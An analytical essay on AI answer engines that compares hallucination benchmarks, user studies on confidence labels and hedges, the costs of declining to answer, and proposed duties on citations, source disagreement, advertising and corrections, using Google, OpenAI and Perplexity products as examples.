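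Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as a test without tools, so the models could not search the web. The firm has also removed questions that had become too easy. For both reasons, these results are not error rates for search products. Some of the same models also run answer engines. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon began reaching AI Mode in November for people who pay at least $99.99 a month. Carbon's caution may carry over to searches that find nothing useful, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

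Rates from different tests aren't comparable either. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% later the same day. A figure that low must measure something very different from the 59% for Astra's successor.

The 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 also doesn't mean that half of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score as well, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the net score with the hallucination rate gives an approximate breakdown, and shows what different penalties would do:

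| Out of 100 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 |
| Declined or partly answered | 17 | 37 |
| Score with no penalty | 65 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (the net score) | 48 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 13 | 45 |

The scores use unrounded figures. Claude scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, and Gemini scores much higher if each one loses 3 points. These results fit the argument about tests well, since a developer who counted only right answers would prefer Claude, which made more than three times as many errors.

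A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. In September, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Do people judge answers better when they see doubt?

The gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones is a better measure than trust of whether expressing doubt helps them. Lower trust is not an improvement if people reject more answers of every kind. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust, but they didn't measure this gap.

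In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with answers that contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure". Later papers agree that the hedges lowered trust but differ on whether they made users more accurate. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that they did, whereas Poelitz and colleagues report that they did not.

Warren and colleagues tested several ways of showing doubt on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a chatbot's answer to one question, about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with a sentence about how much they agreed, while others had no indicator. The researchers showed both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike.

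On a five-point scale, people rated answers arbitrarily labeled high-confidence about 0.15 points more accurate than those labeled low-confidence. Whether the answer was right made almost the same difference, and neither effect was large. This design can't show whether accurate labels would help, but it does show the risk of inaccurate ones. One wrong answer recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose, and a high-confidence label would have made such an answer slightly more believable.

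Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help when they appear in the right places. They showed 210 people in Britain recorded conversations in which an AI picked puzzle pieces from someone's instructions, and asked whether they would accept each choice. In most versions, participants couldn't see the piece and had to rely on the AI's message:

| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Gap |
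|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| The description, plus hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Participants who saw only the original message could not tell right choices from wrong ones. A precise description alone helped considerably, because people could compare it with the instruction. Hedges on wrong choices helped further, but the researchers could place them so well only because they knew which choices were wrong. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people did worse than with no hedges and rejected many more right choices. Choosing puzzle pieces is very different from answering factual questions, and GPT-4.1 is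 an old model. Still, the experiment shows that badly placed hedges can do harm even when people pay attention to them.

Irons and colleagues compared two aids that an answer engine could offer, passages from the source and an AI-written explanation. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages from it that matched the answer's wording, and a third had an AI's explanation of why the answer was correct or not. The reported averages imply roughly these results:

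| Aid | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points | 25 seconds |

The passages saved time without making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they led people to reject more right answers. The explanations saved more time, but people missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because someone who accepted every answer would still have scored 70%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations, since the researchers had instructed the AI to justify each answer. An explanation that argued both sides might do better. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people seemed to do slightly better with the full text than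 with passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

These results are a reason to show readers the evidence rather than tell them how confident the model is. An engine can show the sentence that supports a claim, state that it found only one source, or quote two sources that disagree. It can do all of this without a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, the part that failed in the puzzle experiment.

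### What silence costs

An engine that declines more often will withhold some right answers. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5, and about 13 fewer wrong ones. Some of this difference probably reflects what each model knows, but if all of it came from caution, the trade would be worthwhile whenever a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right answer did good.

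People who get no answer may also turn to a worse tool. The rule for abstention assumes that silence earns 0, but its value depends on where the reader goes next. Suppose the next source is right with probability q. Silence is then worth 4q − 3 points, and answering is better only if:

4p − 3 > 4q − 3, or p > q

An answer engine should answer if it is more likely to be right than the source the reader would use instead. An engine that is 70% sure should answer, ideally stating its doubts, if the reader would otherwise turn to a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, but it should decline if the reader would otherwise use a hospital's page that is right 95% of the time. This rule ignores the time an answer saves, and there seems to be little evidence on where people go after a refusal. Under this rule, declining probably does less harm on Google's ordinary results page, where the links remain,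 than in AI Mode or a chatbot.

Expressing doubt instead of declining to answer avoids some of these drawbacks, but people who see hedges daily on answers that turn out to be right may reasonably stop reading them. A hedge on every answer would help as little as Google's general notice that AI can make mistakes. The experiments can't show how quickly people would start ignoring hedges, because a typical session lasted less than half an hour.

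### Should Google withhold health answers more often?

Google says it limits overviews on sensitive topics, and it has added rules for health searches, but almost all the questions in the September 2026 study of health overviews still produced one. Of the graded overviews, 13% contained an error that doctors had named in advance, so at most 87% were right. That is enough to justify answering if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does nine times as much. For a question about a drug dose, nine seems more realistic than three, and may be too low.

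However, withholding every health overview would be a mistake, because the risk varies widely between questions. In most emergencies, the overviews told users to seek care with appropriate urgency, and someone with chest pain should not have to search a list of links for that advice. The overviews did worst on questions where an oversimplified answer could leave out something crucial. There, 35.4% of those checked for a specific error contained it, which is too high an error rate to meet even the 75% threshold.

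Google should therefore withhold answers more often when the right answer depends on facts about the patient that the engine doesn't have, as with questions about doses and test results. This conclusion is provisional, because the ranked pages people would read instead might be no better.

Google can express doubt without removing the whole overview. Kalai and colleagues write that a model can signal uncertainty in several ways, including omitting details and asking questions. For example, an overview about liver tests could explain that normal ranges depend on age and sex, and link to a hospital's page instead of giving numbers. Google leaves out citations most often on high-risk medical questions, even though readers have the greatest need for them there.

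Readers seem to want to know about doubts of this kind. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, a higher share than for any other subject. When Google withholds an overview, it could add a line explaining why. "Reliable sources disagree about this" would lead a reader to compare several pages, while "the safe dose depends on your other medicines" would lead them to a pharmacist.

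## What else does an answer engine owe its users?

Expressing doubt or declining to answer helps when an answer is shaky, but researchers have also proposed duties that apply to every answer. Some of them think the problem starts with the decision to write a single answer.

### Should an engine aim for a single answer?

In *Rethinking Search*, written before any of today's answer engines existed, four Google researchers argued that people with a question want an expert, but a search engine gives them a list of places to look (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). Working through the list takes effort, and the person doing it often knows little about the subject. One of their examples was a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned pages to read, and a language model of the time returned a fluent paragraph without sources. The researchers wanted an answer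 that set out the evidence on both sides with references, as a good Wikipedia article does.

The argument for written answers is strongest for people who get little from ranked results. A written answer can explain medical pages in plain words to someone who reads with difficulty, or translate a German page for someone who doesn't know German.

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, replied that people often search to find out what they should be asking. One of their examples is a tenant who wants to know who can help them avoid eviction. The search might find government offices, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A tenant who sees all of these can learn what kinds of help exist, whereas a single answer may blend them together. In another example, an American looks for the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that the right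 number depends on their insurance. A list of links that names different insurers gives them a chance to notice this, unlike an answer with one number.

Part of this argument is out of date. Shah and Bender also claimed that language models can't reason, which has not held up. Their warning that nothing would reliably connect the text to the pages it cited was about Metzler and colleagues' plan to replace the search index with a model, but the engines that followed retrieve pages before they write. The nurse example is also weaker now, because a conversational engine can ask which insurer the person has.

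The eviction example is still valid, since no follow-up question can replace seeing the options. But a written answer could describe those options, link to each, and warn about the companies. The two groups are closer than they seem. Shah and Bender accept that a direct answer can suit a simple lookup, and they consider today's ranked results inadequate because misinformation appears beside credible sources. Metzler and colleagues accept that an answer on a controversial topic has to cover both sides. The two groups still disagree about whether the engine or the reader should weigh the sources.

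It may be more useful to treat the choice between a ranked list and a single answer as a trade between convenience and care. Readers save time with an answer but catch fewer mistakes. Developers lose a way to handle ambiguous queries, because a list can cover several meanings in its first ten links, while an answer usually has to be written for one. An engine that writes answers should keep as much as it can of what the list provided.

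### What experts found missing

Venkit and colleagues drew up the most detailed set of proposals after watching 21 people use an answer engine and Google side by side. They chose participants for their expertise. Each asked questions from their own field, along with debate questions such as why zoos should or should not exist, and described their reactions aloud. A third of them used Perplexity, a third Bing Copilot and a third YouChat. Their comments produced 16 limitations, including these:

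| Limitation | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| Answers lacked detail | 21 |
| Citations did not support or misrepresented the source | 21 |
| Answers to debate questions were one-sided | 19 |
| Answers relied on too few sources | 19 |
| Claims had no citation | 18 |
| Users could not choose or filter the sources | 17 |
| Checking the answer took extra work | 14 |

On average, participants hovered over about 12 sources on Google and opened about 4. On the answer engines, they hovered over only 2 and opened about 1. Part of this difference was unavoidable, since the answer engines displayed only about 4 sources.

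Experts notice mistakes in their own field that other people would miss, so they are good judges of whether a citation fits, but they are a poorer guide to how much detail most readers want. The engines date from 2024, so the study is more useful as a list of things to check than as a description of current products.

Venkit and colleagues turned the limitations into 16 design recommendations, some of which conflict. For example, engines should cite every relevant source for a claim but show only the sources that are necessary. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, converts many of the recommendations into eight measures, and the conflict remains. If an answer makes one claim and cites two pages that both support it, it scores 100% for "citation thoroughness" but 50% for "source necessity", because either page would have been enough.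 Anything below 60% on necessity counts as problematic. The answer would score 100% on both measures if the engine dropped one of the pages, although 19 of the participants had complained about too few sources.

### When a missing source wrongs someone

Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, gives a philosophical reason for some of these duties. She argues that written answers reliably wrong people when three conditions hold together:

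- the answer has no prominently visible sources
- it takes the original authors' place in the reader's attention
- the company's ranking and revenue policies give authors nothing in return and no way to object

She borrows two terms from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Authors suffer testimonial injustice when they lose credibility they deserve, and readers suffer hermeneutical injustice when they lack what they need to interpret a claim. The first term fits loosely, because Fricker was mainly concerned with listeners who disbelieve a speaker out of prejudice, which is not why Google hides a hospital's name. But the complaint doesn't depend on the term. If a doctor writes good advice and the reader credits Google, the doctor loses credit for it, and the reader doesn't know whose judgement they are trusting.

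Ozturkcan's argument is against certain designs, not answer engines as such, since changing the design removes the wrong. An AI Overview with named sources beside it may not meet the first condition for that wrong, but one that shows the important source only after the user clicks a button still may.

Her remedy is to require at least three linked sources in each answer, with the author, outlet and year. She would allow less only when time is critical or accessibility requires it. Even then, the engine would have to keep citations in the text, offer several sources within one click, and record the exception for auditors. A minimum of three is hard to defend, because for a question about descaling a coffee machine, the manual may be the only page worth citing. Requiring the engine to name every page it used would achieve the same purpose without a quota.

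### Citations that support a claim and show its origin

The most widely shared proposal is that every factual claim should have a citation that supports it. The link should appear beside the exact words it supports, because a number at the end of a long sentence doesn't show which part the page supports. Citation recall and precision measure how well an engine's citations support its claims. Venkit and colleagues proposed that under 10% of relevant statements should lack support and at least 90% of citations should be accurate. In August 2024, all three engines missed both thresholds. Between a quarter and a third of their statements lacked support, and at best about two-thirds of their citations were accurate. These figures are approximate because the AI judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

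To meet this duty, the engine must drop true statements that it can't source, or keep so close to the wording of its source pages that the answer becomes less useful. Liu and colleagues suspected some engines of the latter in 2023.

A second duty is to show where each claim came from, since a page can support a claim without being its source. Venkit and colleagues want engines to mark sentences that came from the model's training, perhaps with a colour. Ozturkcan proposes a panel that states whether the engine quoted a page, paraphrased it or relied on training. Metzler and colleagues had already noted that both ways of producing citations have problems. Training a model to write and cite in one step is hard, and adding citations to finished text in a separate step may produce citations that don't match the text.

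Labelling each source "used to write this" or "found afterwards" would be enough for most readers. Outsiders would struggle to check these labels, but the company could test one by removing the page from the prompt and generating the answer again. If the warning about vinegar still appears without the manual, the manual was probably not its only source. Testing every answer this way would multiply the computing cost, but the company could afford to test a random sample and publish how many labels were right.

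### Disagreement, dates and kinds of source

Metzler and colleagues, Venkit and colleagues, and Aral and colleagues all want engines to show when sources disagree. The simplest way is to add a sentence to the answer saying who disagrees and about what. The 2024 scorecard counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. By that measure, between 50% and 80% of each engine's answers were one-sided. Perplexity's answers were the longest, averaging almost 19 statements, and the most often one-sided, so lack of space was not the reason.

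This measure is crude, because an answer passes even if it has ten statements on one side and one on the other. On a settled question, passing may even be a fault. Shah and Bender warn against "false balance", in which a fringe idea appears as the equal of a well-supported one, and say that readers need to know how much support each view has. An auditor could instead compare the positions in the answer with those in the retrieved pages. But a position can appear in many pages and still be wrong, so someone would still have to judge the evidence, which is a greater burden than the extra sentence.

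Showing the date and kind of each source is easier. Ozturkcan asks for the author, outlet and year, Venkit and colleagues want the type of page, and Metzler and colleagues want to know whether it is the primary source. A label such as "Manufacturer's manual, 2019" takes three words, and an auditor can check it against the page. But dates on web pages can mislead. A page updated yesterday may rely on figures from 2006, and readers need the date of the figures.

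### Advertising, corrections and plain links

Shah and Bender argue that a search system should not let commercial interests pass as objective information. In a ranked list, an advertisement is a separate item that the engine can label. In a written answer, a payment could change which product a sentence recommends, and a label above the whole answer wouldn't identify that sentence. The clearest rule is that payments must not affect the text and advertisements must stay outside it. An auditor with access to the system could generate answers to the same questions with advertising switched on and off, and look for differences beyond the normal variation. The company would give up some revenue under this rule, and the rule wouldn't cover commercial interests within the sources, such as a review by a paid affiliate. That is another reason to label the kind of source.

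Correcting an answer engine's mistakes is harder than correcting a newspaper's, because each reader may have seen a different answer. Fixing the system helps the next person who asks but leaves earlier readers with the mistake. Shah and Bender call for ways to seek redress, at least when a system repeats social biases, and Ozturkcan wants public audits. An engine's operator could go further by keeping a public log of serious errors and notifying signed-in users who had seen them. Two useful measures would be the time from complaint to correction and the share of reworded questions that still produce the error. Google initially did poorly on the second measure, since reworded questions about liver results still produced the error. The log would need staff, and it would have to leave out the names of people who were falsely accused to avoid spreading the accusations further.

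Finally, an answer engine owes its users an easy way back to plain links. Shah and Bender want clear hand-offs between search tools, so that a person can move from asking to browsing. Google's "Web" filter partly provides this for AI Overviews, but AI Mode has no list of plain links. An auditor could count the clicks between the answer and the list, and check whether the engine saves a user's preference. A hand-off takes up almost no space, though people may use the company's answers less. A good one would also show the searches that the model ran. Someone with a filter coffee machine could then see that the model had searched for "espresso machine descaling schedule" and correct it.

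### What the companies say they aim for

Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all endorse accurate citation in some form, so critics can hold the companies to their own aims on the first duty.

Google promises less on the other duties in its documentation. It promises supporting links and more diverse links, but it doesn't promise to tell readers where a claim came from or that the linked pages disagree. The five qualities that Metzler and colleagues wanted in an answer (authoritative, transparent, unbiased, diverse in perspective and accessible) come closer to covering all the duties. However, they included a disclaimer that the paper was a research proposal and not a plan for any Google product. Reid's test for showing an overview is that it should be high in quality and add something to the page. That test could justify all of these duties or none, because Google decides what counts as quality.

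### One answer, rewritten

Suppose someone asks whether a daily glass of red wine is good for the heart. The engine finds two pages, both invented for this example. One is a wine retailer's blog post from 2016, which says yes because moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks than non-drinkers. The other is guidance from a national health agency, dated 2025. It reports the same figures but explains that many non-drinkers may have given up alcohol because they were ill, and it advises against drinking for the heart. The engine writes 28 words and cites both pages at the end:

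> A daily glass of red wine is good for your heart. Moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks than non-drinkers, and the resveratrol in red wine keeps arteries flexible.

Neither page mentions resveratrol, so that claim has no support. The answer also hides the agency's disagreement with the retailer, and the citation makes it look as if the agency agrees. A version that meets the duties could read:

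> The national health agency advises against drinking red wine for your heart (guidance, 2025). Moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks than non-drinkers, but the agency says this may be because many non-drinkers gave up alcohol after falling ill. A wine retailer cites the same figures as evidence that a daily glass is good for you (blog post, 2016). This answer was written from both pages. You can switch to plain results or report an error.

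| Change | Words | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the claim about resveratrol | −9 | Loses a detail that may be true |
| Report the agency's advice and the disagreement | +34 | Has to follow an argument instead of a simple yes |
| Give the kind and date of each page | +5 | Slightly more clutter |
| State which pages the engine wrote from | +4 | Slightly more clutter |
| Add links to plain results and to report an error | +6 | Almost none |

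The new answer has 68 words and takes about ten seconds longer to read. Most of the extra length describes the disagreement, which matters most to someone deciding whether to drink. The answer gives the better-supported advice first, because opening with "sources disagree" would put a retailer's blog on the same level as a health agency. It didn't need an advertising label, since the retailer had not paid the engine, but calling the source a wine retailer lets the reader see its commercial interest.

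### Do these duties ask more than ranked results ever did?

Ranked results never met all of these standards. They listed misinformation beside good pages, and no search company promised that the pages it listed were right. It can seem unfair to demand more of answer engines, which are often more convenient.

Ranked results largely met four of the seven duties by their nature. A list names the website beside each link and often gives a date, keeps pages that disagree separate, can set advertisements apart, and consists of plain links. In meeting these four duties, answer engines would only be restoring what they removed. The other three duties (support, origin and correction) are new because the engine now does work that each page's author used to do. That author made the claims, knew where they came from and could correct them.

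The objection is stronger against strict versions of the duties. A reference book with an occasional unsourced sentence is still useful, and small companies might not be able to afford checks that Google could easily pay for. Regulators or companies could set the standard according to the risk, with stricter checks for drug doses than for the year a museum opened.

### Would readers notice the additions?

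Many would not, given how rarely people click on cited sources. Making citations more convenient may not help much either. Participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues liked Copilot's citations, which show source details when the user hovers over them. Yet Copilot's users hovered over about as many sources as Perplexity's (2.1 on average) and opened fewer (0.8, compared with 1.3). With about seven people per engine, the difference in opened pages could easily be chance, but nothing in these results suggests that the previews led to more checking. A panel that readers have to expand would probably do no better.

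Several of the duties help users even if nobody clicks a link. Everyone who reads the rewritten answer avoids the unsupported claim about resveratrol and sees the agency's advice first. Other duties need only a few readers to check the answers. The Guardian and the charities it consulted checked the overviews on liver tests, and when Google removed those overviews, the change affected everyone who searched for the same thing.

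People may also look more closely when something surprises them. Venkit and colleagues' participants hovered over about three sources and opened 1.7 when a debate question went against their own opinion, compared with hovering over one and opening 0.5 when it matched. A visible disagreement might have a similar effect, although the study did not test this.

A company should also make its answer engine's citations accurate before making them more prominent. Li and Aral found that links raise trust even when they are invalid, so making inaccurate citations more prominent could lead people to trust more wrong answers.
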